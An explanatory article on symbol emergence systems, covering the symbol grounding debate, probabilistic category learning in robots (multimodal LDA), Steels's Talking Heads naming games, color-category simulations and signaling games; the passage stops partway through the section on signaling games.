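# Symbol emergence systems: how language and internal representations shape each other in embodied agents

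## What a symbol emergence system is

A symbol emergence system is a group of agents with bodies and senses, either people or robots, together with the system of signs that develops as they interact with each other and the world. The main example is human society with its languages, where the signs include gestures and traffic signs as well as words. Tadahiro Taniguchi, a roboticist then at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, developed the idea with colleagues in the 2010s. They wanted robots that could pick up language as children do, so they needed a single account of how an agent sorts its experience into categories and how a community comes to share words for them.

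Taniguchi's later paper *Collective predictive coding hypothesis* (2024) gives the smallest example. Two agents are looking at a stone, and one of them says "bababa". The other may or may not accept this as their word for the stone. Nothing about the stone favors that sound over any other. If the other agent accepts it, and other pairs have similar exchanges, "bababa" becomes an ordinary word in the group, and anyone asking for a stone needs to use it to be understood. Neither agent ever sees what the other has in mind. They can agree on the name even if one groups the stone with hard gray things and the other with things worth throwing.

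### Where the idea comes from

The framework grew out of dissatisfaction with the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. He asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, and not only to the people who read its output. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, an example Taddeo and Floridi retell in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005). Every entry explains marks with more marks, and the shape of a mark gives no clue to what it stands for. In Harnad's proposed solution, the machine makes internal copies of its sensory input, judges how similar those copies are, and then gives one name to each class of inputs that share the features that matter. Words that get their meaning this way can be used to define others. Someone who can recognize horses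 and stripes can learn "zebra" from "striped horse" without ever having seen one. Philosophers still treat the problem as open. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models circumvent it by drawing on texts whose human writers had already connected the words to the world. Symbol emergence researchers keep Harnad's requirement that signs ultimately trace back to somebody's senses.

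In a programming language such as Lisp, a symbol is an address in memory with a name and some properties attached. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, calls these c-symbols to distinguish them from the m-symbols of art, language and ordinary life, and he thinks no science has seen a worse confusion over a term. Taniguchi's group studies m-symbols and takes its definition from Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who was one of the two founders of semiotics, the study of signs. *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* (Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues, 2018) describes Peirce's symbol as having three parts. The sign is the form, such as a spoken word or a gesture. The object is what the sign stands for. The interpretant is the effect of the sign on someone who perceives it, the process of interpretation that takes that person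 from the sign to the object. A sound alone is therefore only a sign (w in the field's formulas), and it becomes a symbol when someone takes it to stand for something. The other founder, Ferdinand de Saussure, used only two parts, the signifier and the signified. The framework needs Peirce's third part because it accounts for context and personal history. The same sound, such as "bababa", can mean slightly different things to two agents, and its meaning can change over generations.

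Semiotics has no working model of what happens inside the interpreter, so the framework turns to the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. Many theories of his day treated knowledge as amodal, meaning that the mind stores it in a code unrelated to the senses. Barsalou (1999), in *Perceptual symbol systems*, proposed that the mind stores pieces of perception itself. When a person looks at an apple or bites into it, the sensory and motor parts of the brain enter some state. Attention selects part of that state, and memory keeps it. The stored part can later stand for apples in general, so hearing the word brings back the color and the taste. Barsalou called these stored pieces perceptual symbols. They are not symbols in Peirce's sense, since nobody exchanges them, and "internal representation" is the clearer name. Barsalou adds an account of the representations an agent has before it has any words,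 which form from the senses upward and have blurred boundaries. Taniguchi and colleagues emphasize the blurred boundaries. They doubt that the brain contains discrete tokens at all, and expect to find patterns of activity or probability distributions instead.

### The system, its two interactions and its loop

*Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues, 2015) traces the diagram at the center of the framework to a book that Taniguchi published in Japanese in 2010. The first organized conference session on the subject followed in Japan in 2011. The 2015 survey uses the term "emergent symbol system" for a human sign system that organizes itself through the physical and communicative interactions of people and robots. The 2018 survey, which came out of a week-long interdisciplinary workshop, makes a distinction that the earlier term did not. It uses "emergent symbol system"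 for the sign system alone, an abstract structure that no single member owns, and "symbol emergence system" for the whole arrangement, including the agents. An agent must be able to form internal representations and negotiate signs with others to belong to the system, so a person qualifies and a robot might, but a dictionary does not.

Each agent takes part in two kinds of interaction. The first is between its body and the world. Infants who handle apples notice that they are alike in color, weight and the thud they make on the floor, well before the word "apple" means anything to them. The agent's sensory input is the observation, o, from which it privately infers the internal representation, z. The second interaction is between agents. It depends on convention throughout because the agents exchange signs, whereas how an object feels in the hand normally does not.

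Naming requires joint attention, in which two agents attend to the same object and each is aware that the other does. Without it, a listener could not tell what the sound referred to. The awareness is the demanding part, and most modelers leave it out, assuming only that both agents have the same object before them when the name is given. Steels, whose robots play naming games, gives them a fixed routine that narrows down the situation enough for a hearer to guess at a meaning and make sense of the speaker's reaction. Even with joint attention, a hearer can know which object the speaker means without knowing which aspect of it the word refers to. Taddeo and Floridi make this point about Kismet, a robot head at MIT that learned the word "green" from a trainer who held up a green object. For all the robot had learned, they argue, "green" was the proper name of that one object, as Blackie might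 be the name of a black dog.

In a symbol emergence system, no agent can observe another's internal states. Each is confined to its *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the subjective world that an animal's own senses and movements open up to it. This rules out the engineering shortcut of wiring two robots together and averaging their internal states, and *Collective predictive coding hypothesis* treats the restriction as fundamental to communication of any kind. The Metropolis-Hastings naming game, the field's main algorithm, is interesting because it works even though the agents exchange only names. The restriction also means that agents can check whether they understand a word alike only by using it. Steels gives the example of someone at dinner who asks for the wine and gets the vinegar. Both people learn that the two bottles look alike and that they need a better way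 to tell them apart. He does not expect two people's networks of words and concepts ever to match exactly, even if they talk every day, and thinks they only need to match well enough for the two people to act together.

The two interactions feed a micro-macro loop, a term from the study of complex systems. In the upward half, many local exchanges like the one over the stone add up to conventions that nobody decided on. In the downward half, those conventions constrain the agents who made them. A child's first signs go through both halves. The child makes up sounds and gestures for what it wants, and its parents learn to read them but also correct them. Over time, according to Taniguchi and colleagues, the child's signs drift toward those of the community. The loop counts as emergent in the strict sense because the agents together can communicate, which none of them could do alone. Taniguchi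 and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that a higher level governs whatever the level below leaves open. In this case, convention determines which sound goes with a stone, because the physics of throat and ear does not.

Older theories tended to describe only one half of the loop. Saussure's structuralist successors described the downward half, holding that language divides up the world and that things have no existence apart from the sign system. Jean Piaget, the psychologist of child development, described the upward half, in which a child builds up its world by handling things. The 2015 survey treats the structuralist position as an exaggeration and combines the two halves. The single downward arrow in the diagram covers two claims, and the second needs much more evidence than the first. The first is that conventions constrain speech, which is close to a truism,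 since people who ignore them aren't understood. The second is a substantive claim about minds, that conventions also constrain perception, so speakers of different languages sort the same things differently.

### Emergence in place of grounding

In their 2018 survey, Taniguchi and colleagues argue that the symbol emergence problem replaces Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Early artificial intelligence rested on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that thinking is the manipulation of discrete tokens by rule. Anyone who starts there has a ready-made set of tokens and has to ask how to attach them to the world. But human signs, according to Taniguchi and colleagues, are grounded, dynamic and social. They mean nothing without interpretation, there is no one true version of them for a designer to write down, and what a society shares differs from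 what any member carries in the head. The grounding problem covers how signs are grounded and almost none of their other properties, so Taniguchi and colleagues call it ill-posed. They think the better question is how agents make, share and revise their signs. The difference matters for a household robot, because even if a designer carefully tied a thousand words to its cameras, it would fall behind as soon as the family made up a name for a new cat.

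This criticism is a little unfair to Harnad. His proposal began with sensory copies that were not tokens and used neural networks to find categories, so he is unlikely to have thought that words and the contents of the mind were the same kind of thing. Taddeo and Floridi's version of the problem also requires an agent to work out its meanings from scratch by interacting with its environment and other agents, rather than start with a fixed symbol system. The social criticism is stronger, because Harnad's three stages don't explain why two machines would arrive at the same name for a stone, or why the meaning of the name would later shift.

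Symbol emergence still includes the grounding problem, since every agent in the group has to connect "bababa" with what it sees. The 2015 survey lists groundedness first, and "replaces" is too strong a word for what happens to the old problem, which survives as one component of the new one. But emergence is more than a new name for grounding, because it also raises questions that researchers cannot answer by studying one robot on its own. These questions have measurable answers, and they include whether a group settles on common names, whether its members' private categories move closer together as it does so, and whether pooling their experience makes each member better at telling things apart.

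Steels goes further, arguing against the philosopher John Searle, who claimed in 1980 that a computer manipulating Chinese characters by rule would understand none of them. Steels points out that Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, could already take a command, look around the room and go to the right object. But he grants that Searle had a point, because Shakey's programmers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" meant and coded it in. He thinks training a robot on labeled examples does not remove the difficulty, since people still choose the examples and supply the words. His own robots start with no color categories and no vocabulary. One robot picks a color sample and names it, inventing a word such as "wabado" if it has none. The other points to a sample, and both adjust according to the result. Eventually they succeed almost every time. Steels takes that success as the objective test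 and declares the symbol grounding problem solved.

Taddeo and Floridi raised the main objection to this kind of solution in 2005, three years before his chapter. Under what they call the zero semantical commitment condition, an agent may have sensors, memory and learning algorithms, but it may not start with meanings or receive them from anyone who has them. They tested eight proposals against this condition and concluded that all eight failed. One was by Paul Vogt, who had relied on Peirce's triad and on a guessing game that he and Steels had devised in the 1990s, and their criticism of it applies directly to symbol emergence. They argue that a definition that includes interpretation cannot explain where interpretation comes from. Adding a second agent does not help, just as more people with the same Chinese–Chinese dictionary will not learn more Chinese. They also distrust unsupervised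 learning, in which a program looks for groupings in unlabeled data, because people have to build in its biases and check that the groupings make sense.

The point about Peirce seems right. Calling a robot's label a symbol because it fits the triad doesn't show whether the robot understands it, so the framework should not rely on that classification. The dictionary comparison is weaker because two robots with cameras, unlike two people with a dictionary, have something besides signs to go on. Each robot also learns a little about how things look from the other's position from the name the other chooses.

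The condition itself may also be too strict. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that no solution could meet it, including the one Taddeo and Floridi (2007) proposed in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* after rejecting everyone else's. In their proposal, a robot's first meanings are internal states that accompany its actions, such as following a wall. Müller replies with a dilemma. If the robot has goals, they came from somewhere, which violates the condition as strictly as Taddeo and Floridi apply it to their rivals. If it has no goals, nothing it does can count as right or wrong, and its states have no more meaning than those of a sunflower turning toward the sun.

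Müller is just as critical of Steels. He questions whose success the experiments show, since the experimenters decided what would count as success. He adds that a model of a process need not produce what the process does, just as a model of lactation does not produce milk. But he makes a useful distinction between two problems of grounding. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce what meaning does in behavior. The hard problem is to explain how physical stuff gives rise to meaning at all, including the experience of understanding, and robots that invent words do not solve it. Symbol emergence research addresses the easy problem. Its experiments can show that agents come to use signs in a coordinated way and that those signs carry information about what the agents sense. No score in a naming game could show that a robot understands "bababa" as a person does, but the framework does not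 depend on showing this. Even on the easy problem, the designers help the agents by choosing their sensors and learning rules and by arranging for them to talk at all. How much that help contributes to the result has to be assessed for each experiment.

The stone is also a very easy case. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi says research is most needed on the step from indexical representations to relations between symbols. Peirce called a sign an index when cause or association ties it to its object, as smoke is tied to fire. A name that two agents use only with the stone in front of them is much like an index. But someone who has only had a zebra described to them understands the word "zebra" through other words.

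### A few tools from probability

Researchers mostly describe the private side of the system in terms of probability, and one kitchen example covers what is needed. A cupboard holds unmarked tins, some full of rice and some of dried pasta. Someone takes one down, shakes it and hears a soft hiss. The contents are a hidden variable, z: they cause the sound, but the person shaking the tin has no direct view of them. The hiss is the observation, o. A generative model is an account of how hidden causes produce observations, and here it has two ingredients. The prior says how common each kind of tin is before anyone listens, say 3 in 10 for rice and 7 in 10 for pasta. The likelihood says how often each kind hisses, say 9 times in 10 for rice and once in 10 for pasta. Run forward, the model invents tins and their sounds. Run backward, by Bayes' rule, it gives the posterior, which is the probability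 of the contents once the sound is known:

p(rice | hiss) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

A robot has a harder job because nobody tells it that rice and pasta are the kinds to look for. It has to find the kinds and learn what each sounds like at the same time. With many hidden variables, the exact sum takes too long to compute, so programs approximate the posterior, either by drawing samples from it (Markov chain Monte Carlo) or by fitting a simpler distribution to it (variational inference).

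If a flatmate calls out "rice" from the next room, and she is reliable enough to raise the prior for rice to 0.8, the same hiss makes the probability of rice 0.72 / 0.74, or about 0.97. Her word has changed how the listener interprets the sound. *Collective predictive coding hypothesis* models the downward half of the loop in the same way, with the shared sign w acting as a prior on each agent's internal representation z.

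Two scores come up again and again in the experiments. The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, compares two ways of grouping the same objects and pays no attention to what anyone calls the groups. It works on pairs. Take six tins, three of rice and three of pasta, and a robot that puts two of the rice tins in one group and the other four tins in a second. Six tins make 15 pairs. The robot puts 7 of these pairs together, the correct grouping puts 6 together, and 4 pairs appear in both. Random groupings of the same sizes would have 7 × 6 / 15 = 2.8 pairs in common on average, and the formula takes the mean of 7 and 6, which is 6.5, as the ceiling:

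ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.32

A perfect match scores 1, chance scores 0, and anything worse than chance scores below 0. One misplaced tin lowers the score a lot here because it makes several pairs wrong at once, but among a hundred tins the same mistake would barely change it.

Kappa measures whether two agents use the same sign for the same object. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. If two people label ten tins "rice" or "pasta", each says "rice" five times and they agree on eight tins, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. If each says "pasta" nine times and they still agree on eight, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa drops to about −0.11. The correction is meant for pairs like this, who usually agree but whose labels convey almost no information. Kappa can also be low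 when ARI is high. If two agents both sort an even mix of the two kinds of tin without a mistake but use opposite names for them, each gets an ARI of 1, while the kappa between them is −1.

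## How a robot forms categories from sight, sound and touch

Before agents can agree on a name for something, each has to sort what it senses into categories. The roboticists Tomoaki Nakamura, Takayuki Nagai and Naoto Iwahashi developed multimodal latent Dirichlet allocation (MLDA), which has been the main method for this in symbol emergence research since 2009. MLDA groups objects that look, sound and feel alike, without needing labels.

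MLDA adapts latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that finds topics in documents using only which words appear in the same documents. For example, articles about football tend to contain "goal" and "referee", while articles about cooking tend to contain "oven" and "flour". MLDA treats each object as a document and the features the robot measures as its words.

### What the robot records

*Online Object Categorization Using Multimodal Information Autonomously Acquired by a Mobile Robot* (Araki, Nakamura and colleagues, 2012) describes a robot that collects all its sensory data itself. When it finds an unfamiliar object on a table, it picks the object up, places it on a small turntable in its other hand and takes 36 pictures. It closes its fingers around the object five times while 162 pressure sensors record the contact. Finally, it shakes the object next to a microphone in its hand. The program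 discards the quietest stretches of sound because they may contain only the noise of the arm's motors.

The next step turns these recordings into counts. The pictures of one object yield 10,000 to 15,000 descriptions of small patches, and the program matches each patch to the nearest of 500 typical ones. The result is 500 counts, one for each typical patch. The program processes sound the same way, using 50 typical snippets. For touch, it fits a curve to the rising pressure at each sensor, keeps two numbers related to hardness and matches them to one of 15 types. The counts leave out where on the object each feature was, so two objects with the same parts in different places would look much the same to this robot.

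### One hidden category for all the senses

MLDA is a generative model, and it is easiest to follow in a simplified version where each object belongs to exactly one category, z. Write o_v for what the robot sees, o_a for what it hears and o_h for what it feels. The probability of the whole recording is then

p(o_v, o_a, o_h) = Σ_z p(z) p(o_v | z) p(o_a | z) p(o_h | z)

The product means that the senses are independent of each other once the category is known, so the categories have to account for every connection between the senses. If shiny things are usually hard, the model can represent this only with a category whose members are both shiny and hard. In *SERKET*, Nakamura, Nagai and Taniguchi (2017) concede that real sensor data rarely satisfy this independence assumption, so they stack several models in layers.

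The full model is more flexible. Each object has a set of proportions, θ, such as 0.9 rattle and 0.1 soft toy, and every single feature has a category of its own:

p(θ, z, o) = p(θ) ∏_m ∏_i p(z_mi | θ) p(o_mi | z_mi)

Here m indexes the senses and i indexes the features that each sense recorded. The model generates an object's features by first drawing the object's category proportions, θ. For each feature, it then draws a category according to those proportions, and a patch, snippet or pressure type according to how common each is in that category. All the senses share one θ, so the proportions have to fit the data from all of them. The category with the largest share counts as the object's category. The "Dirichlet" in the name refers to the prior distribution on θ.

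To run the model backward, the program uses Gibbs sampling, a kind of Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts by giving every feature a random category. Then it takes one feature at a time, ignores that feature's present category, and draws a new one. The probability of drawing category k is proportional to

(n_jk + α) × (n_kf + β) / (n_k + Vβ)

In this formula, n_jk is the number of other features of the same object j that are now in category k. The count n_kf is how often feature f appears in category k across all objects, n_k is the total count of that sense's features in category k, and V is the number of feature types for that sense, such as 500 for sight. The small constants α and β keep every probability above zero. The first factor makes features of the same object more likely to share a category, whichever sense they came from, and the second makes objects with features in common more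 likely to share one.

Suppose the feature is a rustle from a bag of snacks. The bag has 60 other features in category A and 30 in B, but rustles make up 5% of the sounds in A and 20% of those in B. Leaving out the constants, A scores 60 × 0.05 = 3 and B scores 30 × 0.2 = 6, so the rustle is assigned to B with probability 2/3. If it is assigned to B, the bag's other features become slightly more likely to be assigned there too. After many passes over all the features, the counts settle.

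### Predicting one sense from another

Once the robot has categories, it can guess at what it has not yet sensed. Take a robot with two equally common categories, soft toys and rattles. It sees something brightly colored with a face on it. Say 80% of soft toys look like that and 20% of rattles do, so the probability of a soft toy is now 0.8. If 5% of soft toys and 90% of rattles make a noise, the probability that this object will make a noise when shaken is

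p(noise | look) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22

The robot then squeezes the object and feels that it is hard. Since 10% of soft toys and 90% of rattles are hard, the probability that the object is a rattle rises to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, and the probability that it makes a noise rises to about 0.64. The robot has no rule directly connecting sight and touch to sound, so it uses them to infer the category and then uses the category to predict the sound. Nagai's group regards this ability to predict as the basis of understanding an object. Prediction is at least a practical way to test a category, because the robot can shake the toy to check whether it was right.

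### Words as one more observation

Words enter the model in the same way as sounds. While Araki's robot examined each object, a volunteer described it, and the program counted the nouns and adjectives. The counts of 145 different words formed a fourth set of data, which adds one more factor, p(w | z), to the product. Suppose the volunteer says "rattle" about the toy with the face, and people use that word for half of all rattles but only 2% of soft toys. The probability that the toy is a rattle is then 0.1 / 0.116, or about 0.86, even though its look favored a soft toy.

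Words get their meaning from the categories through the same calculation run in reverse. The robot looks at, squeezes and shakes a new object, infers its probable category, and finds the words associated with that category. Araki and colleagues tested this with 11 objects not used in training, one from each category. At best, 79.4% of the words the robot produced were suitable. It could produce "plushie" for a new soft toy even if it had heard the word for only one other soft toy. It did poorly with color words because every category contained red objects and no category represented redness. Taniguchi and colleagues report in their 2015 survey that later versions of the robot sort the same objects several times, emphasizing different senses, and so also form categories for "red" and "soft".

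Words also change the boundaries between categories. Shampoo and plastic drink bottles sound alike when shaken, and yarn feels like a soft toy, so Araki's robot tended to merge each pair into one category when it had heard few names. When someone calls several of the bottles "shampoo", the shared word leads the robot to group them together. This changes the sounds and shapes typical of that category, which can affect how the robot sorts a bottle that nobody has named. The robot put 76% of objects in the right category with names for 5 of the 39 training objects, 82% with names for 20, and 100% with names for all 39.

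The researchers judged the model's categories against the way nine people had sorted the same objects. The people agreed with one another most when they made 11 groups, so the researchers set the model to find 11 categories and used the most common human sorting as the answer key. The names also came from people and carry information about the answer key, so part of the improvement is unsurprising. The scores do not establish that categories learned with words are better for predicting, say, how an object will sound.

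The accuracies that Araki and colleagues list all involve names for at least a few objects, so the experiments in *SERKET* are more useful for a result without words. They used 50 household objects of ten kinds, including cup noodles, spray cans and floor cleaner.

| Information available to the model | Objects in the right category |
|---|---|
| Sight, sound and touch | 72% |
| The same senses, plus words picked out of speech | 80% |
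| The same senses and speech, with categories also helping to recognize the words | 94% |
| Sight, sound and touch, plus the movements people make with the objects | 94% |

The rows come from two separate experiments, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide to what words add. Still, 72% is far above the 10% or so expected from guessing among ten kinds, which supports a claim in the 2015 survey that a robot can form roughly human categories without a human sign system. The last row involves no words. A camera tracked a person's joints as the person poured, threw or wiped with each object, and this information helped as much as speech did. Words seem to help here because they give extra information about what belongs together, and watching people use things can do the same.

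### More categories, places and unbroken speech

A robot in a home can't know in advance how many kinds of object it will find. Nakamura and colleagues replaced the fixed number of categories with a hierarchical Dirichlet process, a prior that always gives some probability to a new category. A new category lasts only if enough features are assigned to it. *Online Joint Learning of Object Concepts and Language Model* (2016) applied this version to 499 objects over more than 100 hours with one person, about ten times as many objects as in most of the laboratory tests. Another version arranges categories in a tree, with "plastic bottle" under "water container".

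Mobile robots can form categories of places as they do of objects. *Robot Concept Acquisition Based on Interaction Between Probabilistic and Deep Generative Models* (Kuniyasu, Nakamura and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2017 system that combines MLDA with a program that maps the robot's surroundings while working out where the robot is. A single hidden category has to predict the robot's position, what its camera records there and what people say about the place. "Kitchen" becomes a region of the map with a typical appearance and a name. The robot can start without a map or a vocabulary.

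Araki's robot had a dictionary that split sentences into words. Infants have no such dictionary and hear speech with few gaps, so the robot should have to find the words too. A robot without a dictionary also mishears a great deal. In *Multimodal LDA and Unsupervised Word Segmentation for Learning Word Meanings*, Nakamura, Araki and colleagues (2013) give the example of the Japanese word *nuigurumi*, a stuffed toy, which the robot sometimes heard as *uigurumi* and stored as a separate word. Their program keeps the ten most likely transcriptions of each sentence, cuts each into words in up to 20 ways, and selects the version that best fits what the robot sees, hears and feels. If the robot already associates *nuigurumi* with soft toys, it will choose that word over *uigurumi* when holding one. With this method the robot sorted 90% of 50 objects correctly.

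A year later, Nakamura, Nishihara and colleagues (2014), in *Learning of Object Concept and Language Model Using MLDA and NPYLM*, used the chosen words to improve the speech recognizer. At first the recognizer treats all syllables as equally likely. The program transcribes the speech, divides it into words, picks the words that fit the objects, updates the categories and starts again with what it has learned. In the *SERKET* experiments, this raised the accuracy of speech recognition from 64% to between 74% and 77%, depending on the implementation. The robot still often joined small grammatical words to a noun, as if "bottle of" were one word. But Nakamura and colleagues found that it sorted objects almost as well as it did with hand-typed transcripts.

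These systems still began with a built-in model of speech sounds. *Unsupervised Multimodal Word Discovery based on Double Articulation Analysis with Co-occurrence cues* (2022) describes a program that starts without even that and discovers the sounds and words of the language together, again using sight, sound and touch as clues.

### Robots that start from pretrained models

Many robots of 2025 and 2026 don't form their own categories from sight, sound and touch. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, both from 2025, build on models already trained on huge collections of pictures and text. A robot using such a system can usually name a shampoo bottle the first time it sees one. There is now little practical reason to have a robot work out ten categories from 50 objects just to recognize ordinary household goods.

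Kuniyasu and colleagues say that the earlier robot models were "not truly bottom-up", because people had designed the visual features by hand or had taken them from a network trained on labeled pictures. They built a version that learns its own visual features along with the categories, and it sorted objects about as accurately as the earlier model, but their experiments covered only images and words. They also point out that MLDA can learn from little data and that its results are easy to interpret. Both matter for touch, because recording thousands of objects with a robot's hand is slow and captioned photographs seldom show what something feels like when squeezed. It might make sense for a robot to take its visual features and most of its vocabulary from a pretrained model and learn the rest by handling objects.

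Pretraining on captioned pictures makes symbol emergence harder to study, because the model learns human words and human categories together. Researchers cannot use such a model to find out which categories form before language or how far words then shift them. To answer those questions, they still need a learner that can begin without words.

### The teacher's language does not change

In all of these experiments, people supply the words. *Robots that learn concepts and words through interaction* (Nagai, Nakamura and Araki, 2012) states that the method requires this. As Araki's robot met objects one by one, its program ran many versions of the model with different settings and kept those that best predicted the person's words. With names for 15 objects, this raised accuracy to 83.1%, from 73.0% with the best fixed setting. The process changed the robot's categories to suit the person's language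 but gave the person no reason to change anything.

A robot like this learns an existing language rather than helping to create one. It has only the downward half of the micro-macro loop, in which existing conventions shape a newcomer. The same is true of pretrained robots, though they learn from far more people. Taniguchi and colleagues stress in their 2018 survey that people also invent signs and get others to use them. In the speech experiments, *uigurumi* was an error for the program to remove because the toy already had a correct name. Two robots with no teacher could have adopted it as their name for the toy.

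## Language games in which agents are rewarded for being understood

Two robots that make up a word have no dictionary to check it against, so since the 1990s Luc Steels has tested whether one robot understands the word when the other uses it. His color-naming robots had to pass this test. Much of the later research on artificial languages also rewarded agents for being understood, and the naming games of Taniguchi's group are partly a response to that approach.

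### The Talking Heads experiment

*The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes the best-known version. Two movable cameras face a white board with colored shapes stuck to it. The agents are programs that take turns, two at a time, using the cameras as bodies. An agent can also move over the internet to cameras in another city and play with the agents there. Each agent starts with no words and no categories.

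The speaker turns its camera to part of the board, and the hearer's camera follows. Each agent divides its picture into objects and measures them on scales from 0 to 1, such as horizontal position, vertical position and shade of gray. The pictures always differ a little because the cameras are about a meter apart. The speaker then picks one object as its topic and looks for a category that fits the topic and nothing else in view. Agents make categories by dividing a scale in half, and divide the halves in half again when they need finer distinctions.

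In one of Steels's examples, the board shows a triangle at 0.40 on the vertical scale and a rectangle at 0.85, so the category "lower half" distinguishes the triangle. The speaker has no word for this category and makes up "lu". The hearer doesn't know the word, so the game fails. The speaker then points at the triangle by turning its camera toward it. The hearer looks for a category of its own that distinguishes the triangle and stores "lu" with that category. The next time it hears "lu" in front of the same scene, it can point to the triangle, and the speaker confirms the choice.

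The hearer may still have misunderstood "lu" as "left", because the triangle is also on the left, at 0.35 on the horizontal scale against 0.70 for the rectangle. The two agents would keep succeeding as long as low objects happened to be on the left. The mismatch shows only in a scene with, say, several objects on the left, where "lu" no longer identifies a single object for the hearer. The speaker points again, and the hearer adds "lower" as a second possible meaning. In the public run of the experiment, "bozopite" had two such meanings, large in area and large in width. Most wide objects are also large, so one meaning displaced the other only after the agents had seen enough tall, narrow objects.

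Agents settle on common words by keeping a score for each pairing of word and meaning. In *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, by Steels, Kaplan and colleagues, both agents respond to a success by raising the score of the pairing they used and lowering the scores of its competitors. After a failure, they lower the score of the pairing they used. Suppose a hearer has two words for "lower", "lu" and "bomida", each with a score of 0.5, and scores change in steps of 0.1. One success with "lu" raises its score to 0.6 and reduces the score of "bomida" to 0.4. The agent will now say "lu" when it is the speaker, so other agents may succeed with "lu" and raise its score too. A small lead that began by chance therefore tends to grow until nearly all the agents use the same word. The leading word can still be replaced, as in one population of 20 agents where most preferred "xu" for a meaning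 before "fepi" replaced it.

The first public run lasted four months in the summer of 1999. The population grew to almost 2,000 agents, which played 400,000 games and produced 8,000 words and 500 concepts. About 100 of the words formed a core vocabulary for concepts such as left, right, green and large. The agents did not invent all of the words themselves, because visitors to the project's website could teach them some.

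Steels and his colleagues also tested how much reliable pointing mattered. In a simulation with 20 agents and 10 meanings, no common vocabulary formed while the pointing was very unreliable. One formed once they made the pointing exact, and it survived when they made the pointing unreliable again. But on the physical robots, false feedback from a camera knocked out of alignment destroyed an established vocabulary. In *Lexicon Formation in Autonomous Robots*, Loetzsch later compared such models in simulation and on humanoid robots, and found that the usual ones scale poorly and have trouble with what real robots perceive.

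### Whether categories become shared without words

The Talking Heads agents learn words and categories together, so their success doesn't show whether the categories depended on the words. *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language* (Steels and Belpaeme, 2005) separated the two in simulations of color to compare three views of why people share categories. People might inherit them, learn them separately from the same world, or align them by talking.

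Their agents' environment consisted of 1,269 Munsell chips, the standard color samples that anthropologists show to speakers of different languages. An agent received the measured light from a chip as three numbers, for lightness, red against green, and yellow against blue. Each of its categories was a small network that responded most strongly to certain typical colors and more weakly to colors further from them.

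Agents that learned alone played a discrimination game. An agent saw four clearly different chips, one of which was the target, and had to put the target in a category that did not include any of the other three. If it failed, it made a new category around the target or extended an existing one to include it. Categories it seldom used slowly faded.

In a second set of populations, agents were born with fixed categories. The half that did best at the discrimination game survived, and each survivor left one copy of itself with a possible mutation. In a third set, agents learned their categories while playing the guessing game. The speaker named the category it had found for the target, and a category that led to a successful exchange grew stronger. When the hearer guessed wrong, the speaker showed it the target and the hearer adjusted its category.

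All of these agents learned or evolved to tell the chips apart. Ten agents learning alone got close to 100% within 1,000 games, when randomly made categories would have succeeded about 26% of the time. But they divided up the colors differently. Steels and Belpaeme measured the distance between two agents' sets of categories, with 0 for identical sets, in five populations of each kind. The averages come to:

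| How agents got their categories | Distance within a population | Distance between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| Evolution without language | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| Learning with language | 0.4 | 5.1 |

The measure also depends on how many categories the agents have, so comparisons along a row are safer than comparisons down a column. Agents that learned alone differed from members of their own population almost as much as from members of other populations. Agents that talked were about twelve times closer to their own population than to others, and they understood each other in up to 90% of games. Many of the remaining failures probably involved borderline colors, which people also disagree about.

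Steels and Belpaeme say that agents come to share enough categories only if language influences how they form them. This holds for agents that learn, but evolution produced shared categories without words, because the descendants of a few successful agents took over the population. Evolution was slower than learning, however. When the researchers added four colors to a simpler world, learners adapted after about two dozen more games, while evolving populations needed about 20 generations.

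The chips covered the range of colors without any natural clusters, which made the task unusually hard for solitary learners. Steels and Belpaeme therefore tried again with 25,000 points of color from photographs of nature and 25,000 from photographs of cities. Agents that used a standard clustering method on either set differed from each other about half as much as agents that used it on random colors. But their categories were hardly closer to human color categories, with a correlation of 0.62 for nature and 0.58 for cities, compared with 0.56 for random colors.

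Words may matter more for color than for most things. Nakamura's robots sorted most household objects correctly without words, probably because a spray can differs from a cup of noodles in many ways, while the difference between blue and green is less obvious. Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, objected that color categories are unrepresentative of categories in general. He also thinks naming objects in plain view misses the main advantage of language, which is that people can learn a category from instruction, as in his zebra example.

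Jameson, in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, objected instead that the simulated agents all perceived color identically, although people's color perception varies. Adding this variation would probably make solitary learners diverge even more, which strengthens the case for language. But it would also make agreement harder for the agents that talk, and the simulations do not show how much variation they could overcome.

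### Signaling games and what they maximize

Neural networks have since replaced most of the hand-written scoring rules. The games these networks play go back to the philosopher David Lewis, who used signaling games in 1969 to explain how a convention can exist without anyone first agreeing on it in words. One of his examples was the lantern signal to Paul Revere, one if by land and two if by sea. The opposite code would have worked just as well if both sides had used it.

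Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Emergent Communication*, set out the modern form. A sender network makes an observation x and produces a message m with probability S(m | x). A receiver network gets only the message and gives each possible observation a probability R(x | m). Training changes both networks so as to maximize

J = E[ log R(x | m) ]

where E stands for the average over observations and messages. The logarithm is 0 when the receiver is certain of the right answer, and it becomes more negative as the probability it gave that answer falls.

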